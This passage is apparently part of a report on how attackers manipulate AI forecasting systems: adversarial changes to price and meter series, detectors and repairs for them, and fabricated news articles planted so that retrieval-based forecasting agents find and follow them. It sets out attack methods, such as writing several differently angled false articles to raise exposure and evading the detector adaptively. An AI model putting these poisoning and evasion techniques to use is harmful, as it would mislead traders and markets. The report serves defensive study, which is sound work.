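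Noise can sometimes improve forecasts. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasting in Off-the-Shelf LLMs*, deliberately add small amounts of it. In the 2025 version of the study, this improved the forecasts of nine language models on transformer data at most noise levels, and small amounts tended to work best. The two studies used different data and procedures, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Together they show that sensitivity to noise depends on the dataset and the prompt, so an operator has to measure it on the series in question.

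Models trained on number series have a similar weakness. *TS-Fault* (2026) compared 21 forecasters on clean data and on data with structural faults, such as a disrupted cycle or a broken relationship between series. On clean data, TimesFM ranked first by one measure of error and second by another. But the three pretrained models in the test, TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai, had the three worst robustness scores. The study suggests that they rely on patterns learned in training and cannot adjust when a fault removes them. High accuracy on clean data therefore does not show that a forecaster can cope with tampering.

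### A detector that forecasts from shorter samples

*Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that detects altered data by removing part of the input and checking whether the forecast shifts. An attacker tunes the changes to the full input, so they no longer work together when part of it is missing. Genuine data should give much the same forecast from any reasonable sample. The method works because time-series language models accept inputs of different lengths, and it needs no access to the model's parameters.

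Suppose the input is 480 hourly temperature readings from a transformer. The detector puts the 1st, 3rd, 5th and later odd-numbered readings in one sample and the even-numbered readings in another. Both samples still show the daily cycle, with 12 readings a day instead of 24. The forecaster makes a separate forecast from each, and the detector calculates the correlation between the two forecasts, which is 1 when they rise and fall together and near 0 when they are unrelated. With more than two samples, it averages the correlation over all pairs:

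s = average of corr(ŷᵢ, ŷⱼ) over all pairs of samples i and j

The detector flags a window if its score s is below a threshold. To set the threshold, the operator calculates s for a collection of clean windows and decides how many of them the detector may wrongly flag. In this example the researchers used 66 clean windows and allowed one false alarm, so the second-lowest score, 0.915, became the threshold. They then tested TimeGPT on 66 more clean windows and an altered version of each. The detector wrongly flagged one clean window and missed two altered ones.

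They repeated the test with three forecasters and three energy datasets, using Liu and colleagues' query-only attack. Each cell below gives the false rejection rate, then the false acceptance rate. The ranges for TimeGPT cover three sample lengths.

| Forecaster | Transformer temperature | Electricity, Romania | Electricity, northern Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeGPT | 0–4.5%; 0–3.0% | 0%; 3.7–7.3% | 0.7–5.2%; 0.7–4.5% |
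| Time-LLM | 7.2%; 8.7% | 1.0%; 2.0% | 3.5%; 0.9% |
| TimesFM | 2.9%; 1.9% | 0%; 0% | 3.9%; 1.0% |

The researchers set the thresholds to reject 0.7% to 1.5% of genuine windows, but the actual rate was often higher. For Time-LLM on transformer data, it was five times the intended 1.4%. With so few windows, this could be chance. The data may also have changed between the period used to set the threshold and the period used for testing.

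Detection also depends on the sample length and the tolerated false-alarm rate. With TimesFM on transformer data, the detector missed 8.7% of altered windows when samples had 128 readings, compared with 1.9% when they had 85. With the longer samples, raising the tolerated false-alarm rate from 1% to 3% reduced misses from 8.7% to 2.9% but increased the actual false-alarm rate from 1.9% to 5.8%.

Correlation also ignores the level of a forecast. If one sample leads to a forecast that Pellow's price will rise from $50 to $52, and the other to a forecast that it will rise from $60 to $62, the two forecasts correlate perfectly. When Ma and colleagues measured the distance between forecasts instead, false alarms on the Illinois data fell from 1.0% to zero and misses fell from 6.8% to 1.0%. Distance is probably the better measure for an operator who cares about price levels.

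The researchers estimate that about 30% of the altered windows the detector missed were harmless. Others were not, and in one case the forecasting error tripled.

The extra forecasts also cost money. The researchers paid $99 a month for 10,000 TimeGPT queries. A detector that uses four samples needs five queries per forecast, including the forecast itself, so the same subscription covers 2,000 protected forecasts.

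### Was the attacker adaptive?

Ma and colleagues also attacked TimesFM with three white-box methods, which use the model's parameters. All three did far more damage than the query-only attack. A standard measure of fit, which is 100% for a perfect forecast, fell from 77% to 59% under the query-only attack and to 16% under the strongest white-box attack. The detector still missed at most 1% of the altered windows, with a false alarm rate of 3.9%.

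In another test, the attacker changed only 40% of the readings, and the detector missed 1.0% of the altered windows, compared with 1.9% when every reading had changed. The researchers explain that an attacker who alters fewer readings must alter each one more, so dropping some of them affects the forecast more.

Ma and colleagues describe the sparse attack as adaptive. It challenges one of the detector's assumptions, but neither it nor the white-box attacks were designed to evade the detector. The white-box attackers knew the forecaster's parameters but ignored the defence. A fully adaptive attacker would look for changes that push the forecasts from all the likely samples in the same direction, so that they agree but are all wrong. Ma and colleagues argue that random choices protect the detector because the attacker cannot know which samples it will compare. But in one set-up they count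 only 63 possible combinations of comparisons, few enough for an attacker to prepare for all of them. They also say that the defender keeps the random choice fixed once made, which gives a patient attacker time to discover it.

The detector measures whether a forecast is stable, so it can miss false data that produces a stable forecast. If someone gradually raises a whole price history, for example, the odd-numbered and even-numbered prices show the same false trend, and the forecasts made from them should agree. The detector can also miss a price that someone has moved by actually trading.

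The detector has an optional feature that updates its threshold by adding the score of each accepted window and dropping the oldest score. This reduced misses from 6.8% to 3.9% on the Illinois data. But it might make gradual attacks easier, because an attacker whose mild alterations pass could slowly lower the threshold. The tests did not include such an attack.

The timing of changes can also affect detection. In *INTARG*, Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues (2026) attacked a small neural network that forecasts household electricity use, altering fewer than 10% of time steps. They chose the steps by the width of the model's prediction interval, the range predicted to contain the next value. Errors were up to 2.4 times as large as with an existing attack used at a similar rate. An older detector, unrelated to Ma's, also did worse. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is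 1 for a perfect detector, fell from 0.369 to 0.165 for one type of attack and from 0.581 to 0.018 for another.

Some of the increase in error may come from attacking moments that were already hard to forecast. The paper describes these moments as those when the model is most confident, but its rule selects unusually wide intervals, which normally mean that a model is unsure. The paper also measures errors only at the attacked steps. The fall in detection is the more useful warning, because a detector that copes with changes at random times may fail when the attacker picks the times.

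### When most alarms are false

Even if the detector's error rates held against every attacker, most of its alarms would be false in ordinary use. For TimesFM on the Illinois data, the false rejection rate was 3.9% and the false acceptance rate was 1%. If 100 of every 100,000 windows were altered, the detector would flag about 3,900 unaltered windows and 99 altered ones.

altered windows caught = 100 × 0.99 = 99

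false alarms = 99,900 × 0.039 ≈ 3,896

share of alarms that are real = 99 / (99 + 3,896) ≈ 2.5%

About 39 of every 40 alarms would be false. In the researchers' test, where half the windows were altered, the same error rates would make about 96% of alarms real.

The error rates are uncertain because the test set was small. It had roughly 100 genuine windows and roughly 100 altered ones, so the 3.9% is about four windows and the 1% is one. A few more false alarms or misses would have changed both figures considerably.

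No brokerage can afford to have people investigate 4,000 alarms to find 99 attacks, but software could check most of them. Suppose an automatic comparison with a second supplier cleared 99% of the false alarms and confirmed every real one. About 39 false alarms would remain alongside the 99 real ones, so more than two-thirds of the alarms left for analysts would be real attacks. The comparison only helps if the second supplier's data is independent, rather than bought from the first.

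A detector can also check readings against a forecast. *Attack Detection using Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) proposes the forecasting model TimesFM as a second detector for industrial plants, to catch attacks designed to get past the first. TimesFM predicts the next reading and a likely range for it, so a monitor can flag readings well outside that range. It needs no training on the plant's data. However, it forecasts each series separately, so it could miss two readings that are each plausible but cannot both be right.

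### Repairing the data

After an alarm, a power grid operator still needs a forecast. In *Detect, Repair and Audit* (2026), Shi, Sun and colleagues, including Ma, built a system that detects altered meter readings and then tries to repair them.

Six specialist programs examine different evidence. One looks at the time of day and the season, and another at the statistical properties of the forecast. Others compare the later readings in the window with the system's forecast of them from the earlier readings, a test that requires no future data. A further specialist repeats its check on a smoothed series and, if the result is still suspicious, on the odd and even readings. Each specialist estimates the likelihood of tampering, and a coordinator accepts or rejects the window. The researchers trained all seven programs together on labelled examples, with penalties for missed attacks, false alarms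 and delay. Ma's detector, by contrast, needs only clean data.

The repair stage uses *wavelets*, a mathematical method that separates a series into a slow trend and several layers of finer detail. Tampering often appears as small, rapid changes, so the system shrinks the detail and keeps the trend. For each detail coefficient c and threshold λ,

repaired c = sign(c) × max(|c| − λ, 0)

Coefficients smaller than λ become zero, and larger ones move towards zero by λ. To choose λ for each layer, the system searches the same customer's clean history for a similar window and picks the values that bring the repaired series closest to it. It never substitutes the old window for the new one, because that would replace today's demand with last month's. If no past window is similar enough, it skips the repair and forecasts by carrying recent demand forward.

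The researchers tested the detector on three electricity datasets and two kinds of attack. Its best configuration, built around Time-LLM, had an F1 score above 0.91 in all six combinations. The other configurations were less consistent. Under the attack of Liu and colleagues, versions built around TimesFM scored between 0.78 and 0.79 on two of the datasets, and a Time-LLM version trained with a different method scored in the same range on one of those two. When half of the windows are altered, a detector that flags every window scores 0.67, so 0.78 is not a strong result. TimeGPT's built-in anomaly detector never scored above 0.32.

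Here too, most alarms would be false if attacks were rare. Of the methods the researchers compared for combining the specialists, the best caught 96.2% of altered windows and wrongly flagged 2.2% of genuine ones. With 100 altered windows in 100,000, it would catch about 96 and raise about 2,200 false alarms, so only about 4% of its alarms would be real.

The repair reduced the difference between altered and clean input by between 35% and 83%. Shi and colleagues measure the difference as

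relative squared error = Σ(clean − repaired)² / Σ(clean − average of clean)²

A flat line at the clean window's average would have an error of exactly 1. In the case with the 83% improvement, the error fell from 11.5 to 1.9, so the repaired series was still further from the truth than that flat line, as it was in all six tests. A few windows with almost constant demand may inflate these average errors, since the denominator is then close to zero, but the repaired input is still far from a reconstruction of the original.

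Repairing the data reduced forecast error by 39% to 89% for Time-LLM but by only 9% to 45% for TimesFM, where error is measured against the forecast from clean data.

Repair can also make forecasts worse, especially when the detector has wrongly flagged a genuine window. The researchers count a repair as harmful if it raises the forecasting error by more than 1%.

| Conditions | Reduction in input error | Flagged windows repaired | Harmful repairs |
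|---|---|---|---|
| Usual season | 61.8% | 94.2% | 2.1% |
| Different season | 42.8% | 72.6% | 8.4% |
| Rare event | 29.4% | 55.1% | 9.7% |

Without the check for a similar past window, 5.4% of repairs did harm even in the usual season. Two standard smoothing filters did harm in 10.8% and 12.7% of cases.

Detection and repair together took 7.95 milliseconds on average and 14.50 at worst, within the 16-millisecond limit set by a standard for electricity substations. That limit also covers sending the message, so the slowest cases leave only 1.5 milliseconds for everything else. The researchers used a powerful workstation, and a local control centre may have slower equipment. They also assume an attacker who knows how the defence works but not its exact settings, yet neither attack they tested was designed to evade the detector.

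### Averaging over noise and training on attacks

*Randomized smoothing* limits the effect of small changes without having to detect them. The operator makes many copies of the input, adds different random noise to each, runs the forecaster on all of them and takes the average. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) writes the smoothed forecaster g as

g(x) = average of f(x + e), where e is random noise with standard deviation σ

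A small change to x now makes little difference, because the noisy copies before and after the change largely overlap. If the forecaster's output always lies between 0 and 1, as a probability does, the overlap gives a guarantee. For any alteration whose total size is at most r,

Φ(Φ⁻¹(g) − r/σ) ≤ altered forecast ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(g) + r/σ)

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution, and the total size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

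Suppose the smoothed probability that Pellow's share will rise is 70%, and σ is 1% of the share price. If an attacker changes nine of the last thirty closing prices by 0.1% each, the total size of the change, r, is √9 × 0.1% = 0.3%. Then r/σ is 0.3, and the altered forecast must lie between 59% and 80%, so it still favors a rise. If the attacker instead changes a single price by 2%, r/σ is 2, and the forecast is only guaranteed to lie between 7% and 99%. Adding more noise would extend the guarantee to larger changes but would also obscure the real pattern in the prices.

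The guarantee has other limits. It covers the stability of the model's forecast, so a certified forecast can still be wrong about the true outcome. It also covers only *additive* changes, meaning numbers added to the existing values, as *Position* (2025) explains. A feed that delivers last week's prices as today's could fall far outside it. The operator estimates the average from a limited number of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence, and each copy requires another forecast.

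*Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (2022) applied smoothing to forecasts of single series and found that it usually helped against moderate and strong attacks, though it could make results slightly worse under weak ones. It required no retraining. In the same year, Liu, Park and colleagues extended smoothing to several related series. *Fortifying Time Series* (2026) used it to build anomaly detectors with a guarantee based on dynamic time warping, a measure of distance that suits time series better than point-by-point comparison because it allows one series to run slightly ahead of or behind another.

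*Adversarial training* changes the model instead. The developer repeatedly looks for the most damaging alterations and trains the model to forecast well despite them:

minimise over θ: average of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, δ for the alteration and y for the true outcome. Searching for δ adds computation to every training step. Liu and colleagues estimate that applying such training to a large model like TimeGPT could take months, and a brokerage that rents a closed model cannot do it. Shi and colleagues add that a model trained this way may learn to resist only the attacks used in training.

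The method is more practical for small forecasting models that a firm trains itself, including those whose code a language model wrote. In *Evaluating and defending against adversarial attacks on LLM-generated LSTM Models*, Ghahremani, Podshyvalin and Taheri (2026) tested such models with three kinds of attack and matching defences. The defences reduced the loss of accuracy, but the models remained vulnerable.

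### From electricity to prices

Nearly every defence described here benefits from the daily and seasonal cycles in electricity demand. Odd and even readings give similar forecasts because both contain the daily cycle, and a customer's history usually includes a day much like today. Share prices have no comparable daily cycle. A sudden jump in demand may well come from a faulty meter, whereas one in Pellow's share price may be the market's response to a takeover bid.

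There is little direct evidence from finance. A survey by Zeng and colleagues found that research on attacks against stock forecasts and transaction records had not yet produced effective detection or defence. Ma and colleagues ran one financial test, on the daily exchange rate between the US and Australian dollars. Time-LLM forecast 12 days from the previous 168, and the attack roughly tripled its error, from 0.125 to 0.396. The detector wrongly flagged 2.9% of genuine windows and missed 2.9% of altered ones, about four errors of each kind among 139 windows. Its threshold was 0.907, close to those for electricity, so the forecasts from different samples agreed more than one might expect for a currency. The result is encouraging, but it covers one currency pair, data that end in 2016 and an attack that did not target the detector.

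The defender did worse in a test on share prices. Luszczynski (2025), in *Targeted Manipulation*, trained a conventional neural forecaster on ten years of daily prices for S&P 500 companies, using 100 days to predict the next 20. A white-box attacker altered the past prices to change the forecast's slope, since a customer deciding whether to buy cares most about the trend. The attack could double the slope. A neural network trained to distinguish real price histories from altered ones was right only 57% of the time.

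These two results are compatible because they involve different detectors, different forecasters and attackers with different knowledge. Nobody has tested the sampling detector against Luszczynski's attack on share prices, so a brokerage should not assume that the low error rates on electricity data will apply to its own data.

Luszczynski also designed sample malware that alters the data inside the software library that runs the model. A check on the incoming feed would miss this change because it happens afterwards. The operator would also have to verify the software, or compare the numbers that reach the model with those in the feed. A detector that examines only the price series would also miss a false technical indicator written as text into a language model's prompt.

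Repairing price data is riskier than detecting alterations in it. Shi's wavelet method did the most harm during rare events, when a trading system can lose the most money, and smoothing away a real crash would hide it from the model. A power grid needs a forecast every hour, whatever the state of its data, but a brokerage can usually leave a suspicious price series as it is and hold back the trade while it waits for a second source.

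## How fabricated news changes a forecast

A brokerage can check a suspicious price against a second supplier, but a second news article may come from the same attacker as the first. Suppose someone publishes the false story about Pellow Foods' supermarket order. It changes the assistant's forecast only if the assistant's search finds the story and the model then follows it, and a defender can intervene at either stage. Roughly,

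reversal rate = e × r + (1 − e) × c

where e is the exposure, r is the reversal rate when the model has read the article, and c is the rate at which forecasts switch by chance without it.

Two studies from late 2026 measured both stages. Lu and Zhang used small open models and a very large news archive, while Zhang and Stadie used more capable models and much smaller archives.

### One article among 17.4 million

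Lu and Zhang took 500 questions with known answers from ForecastBench, two-thirds of them originally from the prediction market Polymarket. Their archive held 17.4 million English-language articles from about 10,600 publishers. Publishers' dates were unreliable (some were as late as 2029), so Lu and Zhang dated each article by when a crawler collected it. The forecasters could search only articles from the 60 days before the forecast date, which kept them from reading the outcome.

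Two of the three forecasters ran on Qwen2.5-7B, one with ordinary settings and one with the cautious prompt and stricter relevance filter. The third ran on Hermes-3, a model of similar size. The attacker also used Qwen2.5-7B to write news articles of 350 to 500 words that supported the chosen answer without mentioning the question.

When the ordinary forecaster initially put an event's probability below 50%, one false article changed the forecast to "yes" in 56% of cases. Three articles did so in 70%, five in 74% and ten in 89%. The average probability rose by 0.13 with one article and by 0.27 with ten, so the first article accounted for almost half of the increase.

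The false claim accounts for only part of the 56%. These small models tend to raise their probabilities whenever they read more articles, and five balanced articles alone pushed 30% of the forecasts over the threshold. The researchers did not test one balanced article on its own, so the exact contribution of the false claim is unknown. But a language model also wrote the balanced articles, and they were not always harmless. The published example, for a question about whether the cryptocurrency company Tether would become insolvent, describes subpoenas and repeated failures to meet reserve requirements. Subtracting the effect of such articles may therefore understate the effect of the attack.

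On that question, five false articles raised the forecast from 15% to 95%. The market price implied a probability of 9%, and Tether did not become insolvent. In such cases, the forecaster described the invented events as "recent confirmed developments" in its reasoning and explicitly gave less weight to how rarely such events happen.

### Why a stricter filter helped the attacker

The relevance filter gave the false articles an average score of 5.8 out of 6, compared with 3.4 for genuine ones. Filtering for relevance favours the attacker, who writes articles to address the forecasting question, while reporters cover events that may be only loosely related to it.

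The ordinary forecaster kept up to ten articles that scored at least 4 points, and the cautious one kept up to five that scored at least 5. When the attacker published five false articles, the ordinary forecaster kept an average of 4.1 of them and the cautious one kept 3.7. The stricter filter removed few false articles but left room for only one or two genuine ones.

After subtracting the effect of balanced articles, the attack moved the cautious forecaster's probability by 0.22 and the ordinary forecaster's by 0.18. The share of forecasts that crossed the line rose only from 74% to 77%, which could be chance. The cautious prompt instructed the model to distrust single-source reports and to move far from the base rate only for concrete, confirmed developments. Five invented articles can satisfy both conditions because they look like several sources reporting concrete developments. Lu and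 Zhang changed the prompt and the filter together, so they cannot say how much each contributed.

The publisher's name made almost no difference. The same articles moved the forecast by 0.215 under the names of major news agencies, 0.212 under those of obscure websites and 0.214 under those of the archive's most frequent outlets. The forecaster may have lost the publisher's name when it reduced each article to bullet points, because its instructions for that step do not ask for the source.

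Other systems do respond to a source's apparent authority. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested deep-research agents, which search repeatedly and write a long report. Across six combinations of agent and model, 61% of reports adopted a false conclusion when the documents appeared to come from a high-authority institution, compared with 46% for a low-authority one. For Google's Gemini Deep Research, the figures were 54% and 8%. An attacker could fake this authority, as the researchers did by having a language model make up the institutions.

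### More capable models follow the article too

Zhang and Stadie tested five models on 183 questions about stock returns and 308 prediction-market questions about sports, politics and economic releases. The models were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6, Grok 4.20, GLM-5.3 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash, each from a different company. For each question, a model outside this group wrote one article about an invented event. On the stock questions, the article contained no price or forecast, so the forecasting model had to work out the direction. The researchers searched the web to check that each event had not happened, and one of them read every article before use.

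In the first test, the false article was always at the top of five passages, so the results did not depend on whether the search would find it. The article reversed 82% of opposing stock forecasts and 74% of opposing prediction-market forecasts. On stocks, the reversal rate ranged from 75% for Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.3 Flash to 97% for Grok 4.20. On prediction markets, it was 88% for politics, 83% for economic releases and 51% for sports.

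The genuine article used as a control typically moved a stock forecast by 0.2 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for the false one.

In one example, the system was asked to forecast how Disney's shares would perform over five days. Without the fabricated news, it forecast a rise of 1.4%. After it found an invented report of a $2.5 billion fine from the US Federal Trade Commission, it forecast a fall of 2.4%. In one of its internal forecasts, the system combined the fine with other bad news about Disney and concluded that these risks outweighed a successful film release, which would be sensible reasoning if the fine were real.

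The instructions had warned the models that the evidence might be unreliable and told them to weigh it critically. Even so, 95% of the forecasts based on a single search gave the invented event as a reason, and only 6% questioned whether it had happened.

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) gave fabricated evidence to a small forecasting model and found that its written reasoning concealed the influence in only 2.9% of cases. The reasoning was less reliable when they removed an influential article. In 23% of the cases where the removal had a large effect, the forecast changed without a matching change in the reasoning. An operator who stores the reasoning can therefore often find the article behind a strange forecast, though perhaps only after trading on that forecast.

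### Why a wider search finds the false article

A false article can influence a forecasting system only if the system finds it. Zhang and Stadie added each article to the archive and let five simple forecasters run their own searches. Four of them found it in only 2% to 4% of runs. The fifth, which combines keyword matching with a search by meaning and then reranks the results, found it in 15%. This hybrid search ranks an article highly when it covers exactly the right company and event, as the attacker's article does.

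Publishing eight paraphrases of an article instead of one raised exposure only from 21% to 28%, because the copies competed with one another for the same search. Publishing four articles that presented the same event in different ways raised it from 25% to 59%. One was about earnings, another about competitors, and the others about the share price and the wider economy, so one of them would be a good match for whichever aspect of Pellow's business the assistant searched for.

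A system with many agents searches for all these aspects by itself. The researchers rebuilt two leading forecasting systems, the ten-agent AIA Forecaster and an xAI system that averages eight runs of Grok. At least one agent or run found the single false article in about 90% of cases, compared with 17% for the hybrid forecaster on the same stock questions.

The formula for repeated attempts explains much of the difference. If ten agents each had an independent 17% chance of finding the article, the chance that at least one would find it is

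1 − (1 − 0.17)¹⁰ ≈ 84%

The result is only a rough guide because real agents are not independent and each may search several times. In the 90% figure, an article that reaches one of ten agents counts the same as one that reaches all ten.

Deep-research agents have a related weakness. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) found that for many common topics, including investment advice, the agents repeatedly retrieve the same pages from sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia. Someone who adds a short text to one of these pages can influence the answers to many questions without knowing how users will phrase them.

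The table shows how often each forecasting system found the false article in its own search, followed by the share of opposing forecasts that reversed.

| System | Stocks | Sports | Politics | Economic releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid, one search | 17%; 33% | 23%; 16% | 33%; 31% | 28%; 30% |
| AIA Forecaster | 88%; 33% | 88%; 22% | 98%; 63% | 89%; 46% |
| Grok system | 90%; 41% | 85%; 26% | 97%; 74% | 83%; 57% |

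The politics results show most clearly how searching widely exposes a forecaster to fabricated news. The hybrid forecaster reversed 88% of opposing forecasts when it had read the article, but it found the article in only a third of runs. With chance reversals of about 5%, the formula gives an overall rate of 0.33 × 88% + 0.67 × 5% ≈ 32%, close to the measured 31%. The AIA Forecaster reversed only 63% after reading the article, but it found the article in almost every run, so its overall reversal rate was twice as high. On stocks, the two systems had similar overall rates because most of the hybrid forecaster's reversals happened by chance.

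Plenty of genuine coverage can keep a forecaster from finding a false article. On some prediction-market questions about whether a price would be above a certain level on a certain date, the hybrid forecaster found the false article in only 5% of runs, because many genuine price reports ranked above it. When the researchers gave the model the article directly, the model reversed 88% of the forecasts that had opposed the article's claim. The protection came entirely from competing articles in the search results, and a little-known company like Pellow would not have those.

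### What averaging can and cannot dilute

Averaging many forecasts works well against errors that differ from one agent to the next. It does not remove an error that all the agents share. If m of n agents read the false article, and the article moves each of their forecasts by b, the average moves by

(m / n) × b

Suppose ten agents each predict that Pellow's share will fall by 2%, and a false story raises the forecast of each agent that reads it by 3 percentage points. The average forecast is still a 1.1% fall if three agents read the story, but becomes a 0.4% rise if eight do.

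When the article appeared in every agent's first search result, the AIA Forecaster reversed 54% of its stock forecasts that opposed the article, compared with 80% for simple forecasters using the same models. Most of this improvement came from each agent reading more, since the false article was one of about 22 passages instead of one of five, and averaging across agents added little. The article changed the decision (up, down or no call) in 60% of cases for a single search, 39% for an individual agent and 34% for the final average.

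Even that protection depends on the model. When Zhang and Stadie ran the AIA Forecaster with Grok 4.20, it reversed 96% of opposing forecasts, about the same rate as a single call to Grok. The other passages were still present but had little effect on its forecasts.

The AIA Forecaster's supervisor was the only component that considered sources. In 29% of attacked runs, it noted that only one report mentioned the event or that other coverage omitted it. But its forecast replaces the agents' average only when its confidence is high, which happened in 10 of 300 runs. When the system ran its own searches, the supervisor overrode the average in 15 of 180 runs, and 11 of those changes moved the forecast in the direction the attacker intended. In all 11, the supervisor's own searches had found the false article.

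### Two false articles that disagree

An attacker may want a forecast to be useless rather than wrong in a particular direction. Zhang and Stadie tried this on 41 stock questions by giving simple forecasters two invented articles with opposite implications. A careful analyst might respond with a forecast close to zero, too small to act on.

The models made larger forecasts when they saw two opposing articles. The typical forecast was almost twice as large as without an attack, and the share of forecasts too small to act on fell from 68% to 31%. Forecasts followed the attacker's main article in 44% of cases, compared with 86% when that article appeared alone.

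Of the models' 614 written rationales, 83% mentioned that the articles conflicted, but none hedged on the direction of the forecast. In one case, the models read about an invented supply contract between Texas Instruments and Apple and an invented antitrust lawsuit against Texas Instruments. They forecast a rise of 4.0% when the contract came first and a fall of 6.5% when the lawsuit came first. This example is extreme. On average, coming first made an article prevail only about 9 percentage points more often.

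The instructions may have contributed to this overconfidence. They required a numeric answer and a rationale of two or three sentences. The models could still have answered "flat" or given a number near zero, but they had no way to report a wide range or ask for more evidence. Without a test of different instructions, it is unclear how much of the behaviour comes from the models themselves.

In the AIA Forecaster, the opposing articles partly cancelled out because some agents followed one and some followed the other. The share of forecasts that followed the main article fell from 79% to 53%. Even so, fewer forecasts were too small to act on than without an attack (61% versus 76%).

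### The effect at 7 and 30 days

False news had less effect on longer-range forecasts. Zhang and Stadie tested forecasts for 37 shares from ForecastBench at 7 and 30 days, again giving the systems the false article. At 7 days, simple forecasters reversed 72% of the forecasts that had opposed the article, compared with 54% at 30 days. The AIA Forecaster's rate fell from 53% to 38%, and the Grok system's from 95% to 39%.

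The study does not test why, but a single event may matter less to a price a month away because other news will have arrived by then. Lu and Zhang saw a similar pattern. Their attack was weakest on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, which have longer horizons, though these questions also state more precisely what counts as "yes". The figures concern how far ahead the system is forecasting, not how long a false article remains effective after publication.

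### How far the evidence agrees

Both studies found that one fabricated article is often enough to change a forecast and that models treat it as fact. Zhu and colleagues tested the effect of false documents on a different task. None of their agents' reports adopted the false conclusions without false documents, but 54.7% did with one and 58.3% did with five.

Timing mattered more than the number of documents. When the false material appeared at the start of the research, 40.5% of reports adopted it, compared with 85.5% when it appeared just before the final writing. Later searches may have turned up evidence against the early material, while the late material went into the report with little further research. This suggests that stories a trading assistant finds in a last-minute news check need particular care.

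The two forecasting studies differ most in how often the search retrieved false articles. In Lu and Zhang's study, it returned 84% of them, even with 17.4 million genuine articles in the archive. Zhang and Stadie's hybrid forecaster retrieved false articles in 17% of runs on stocks, although each archive had fewer than 5,000 passages. The design of the search probably explains much of the difference. Lu and Zhang's forecasters wrote five queries for each question and kept the 20 closest articles, while the hybrid forecaster ran one search and kept five passages. The false articles also differed, since those about stocks reported an event from which the reader had to infer the answer.

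High exposure to false news does not always have a large effect. In *AutoRedTrader*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) attacked an agent that traded Bitcoin. False items made up 69% of the news it retrieved, but only 26.67% of its decisions changed. The attack could also alter the agent's instructions, yet its effect was weaker, possibly because it made small edits to genuine news instead of inventing events.

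None of this shows how often an attack would succeed against a forecaster in commercial use. The AIA and Grok systems tested were copies built from published descriptions, without the original web search and ranking. The researchers chose any settings the descriptions left out, and they measured exposure on small archives. On the open web, a false article would compete with far more pages. Lu and Zhang tested a large archive, but only with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Neither study tested a capable model searching the live web, which is the combination a brokerage most needs to know about, because doing so would mean publishing false news.

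The archives were also frozen. In live news, a false story may attract a denial or disappear within hours, and a system that searches later could find the correction. Neither study tested how a forecaster weighs a false story against a genuine denial.

### False stories in real markets

Even a quick denial of a false report can come too late to prevent harm. On 7 April 2025, a false X post saying the US government was considering a pause in its new tariffs appears to have set off multitrillion-dollar swings in the stock market, according to Michigan Public's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs* (2025). CNBC showed the headline on air while its presenter noted that the origin was unclear. Market Index's *How a false X post triggered a brief trillion dollar rally* reports that Reuters then published the claim, citing CNBC. A forecaster searching at that moment could have found the story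 at two reputable outlets, neither of which was an independent source.

A report from a smaller outlet can be enough to move a share price. In November 2025, the website ABC Money UK reported that an investor group wanted to buy the pizza chain Papa John's, and the shares rose by almost 19%. Strnad (2025) reports in *Why Papa John's (PZZA) Shares Are Trading Lower Today* that the next day the article vanished, the shares fell by 5.8%, and a source told Bloomberg that there were no such talks. Hunterbrook Media's *$PZZA Gate* called the episode an apparent market manipulation scheme. Hunterbrook's affiliated fund had bet against the shares, so it stood to gain if they fell.

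False stories have also come through more official channels. Zhang and Stadie cite a fraudulent 2021 press release about a partnership between Walmart and the cryptocurrency Litecoin. Litecoin's price rose by about 30% before Walmart denied the story. In 2015, someone filed a false takeover offer for Avon in the US securities regulator's database, and Avon's shares rose by 20%. A system that treats every item from a press-release service or an official filing database as true would have accepted both stories.

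Small companies are probably the easiest targets. *Fake News in Financial Markets* (Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner, 2017) found that fake articles temporarily moved the share prices of small firms but not those of large ones. The effect was stronger for firms with little media coverage, where a forecaster's search would find few genuine articles to weigh against a false one.

Invented news can also reach a forecaster when nobody is trying to deceive it. Columbia Journalism Review's *Polymarket calls itself News 2.0. Its AI is feeding users fabrications* (August 2026) examined the AI-generated news timelines that Polymarket displays beside its bets. Almost a third of the markets with these timelines cited Associated Press links that did not lead to real articles. One entry reported that the US politician Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had announced a run for president, which she had not. A forecaster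 whose search included these pages could read about an invented event under the name of a major news agency.

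## Filtering and separating retrieved news

Some of the invented stories on Polymarket's timelines cited the Associated Press, and a forecaster can't tell from the text that the agency never published them. An operator can try to keep such stories from the forecaster, or arrange the forecast so that no single story determines it. Researchers have tested both approaches, which work against an attacker who isn't expecting them but also deprive the forecaster of some genuine news.

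### Restricting the sources

Lu and Zhang tried the simplest precaution, a list of permitted publishers. They kept the 2,000 most frequent of about 10,600 in their archive. When five false articles per question came from obscure websites, the list reduced the share of forecasts that changed sides from 74% to 14%, roughly the rate at which forecasts switched by chance. The list did not make forecasts less accurate when there was no attack.

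When the same false articles carried the names of permitted publishers, 77% of forecasts changed sides. In a crawled archive, the publisher's name is text supplied with the article, so an attacker can write anything there. An operator with its own crawler could record each page's web domain, which is harder to forge, but one that buys articles from an aggregator may see only the publisher's name.

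An attacker may not need to forge a publisher's name. Zhang and Stadie point out that a typical list of allowed publishers would admit paid press-release wires, which carried the false story about Walmart and Litecoin. A list based on how often publishers appear also excludes small publishers, including honest ones.

A digital signature would tie an article to its publisher. The publisher uses a secret key to calculate a code from the text and attaches the code to the article. Anyone can check the code with the publisher's matching public key, and the check fails if the text has changed or if somebody else signed it.

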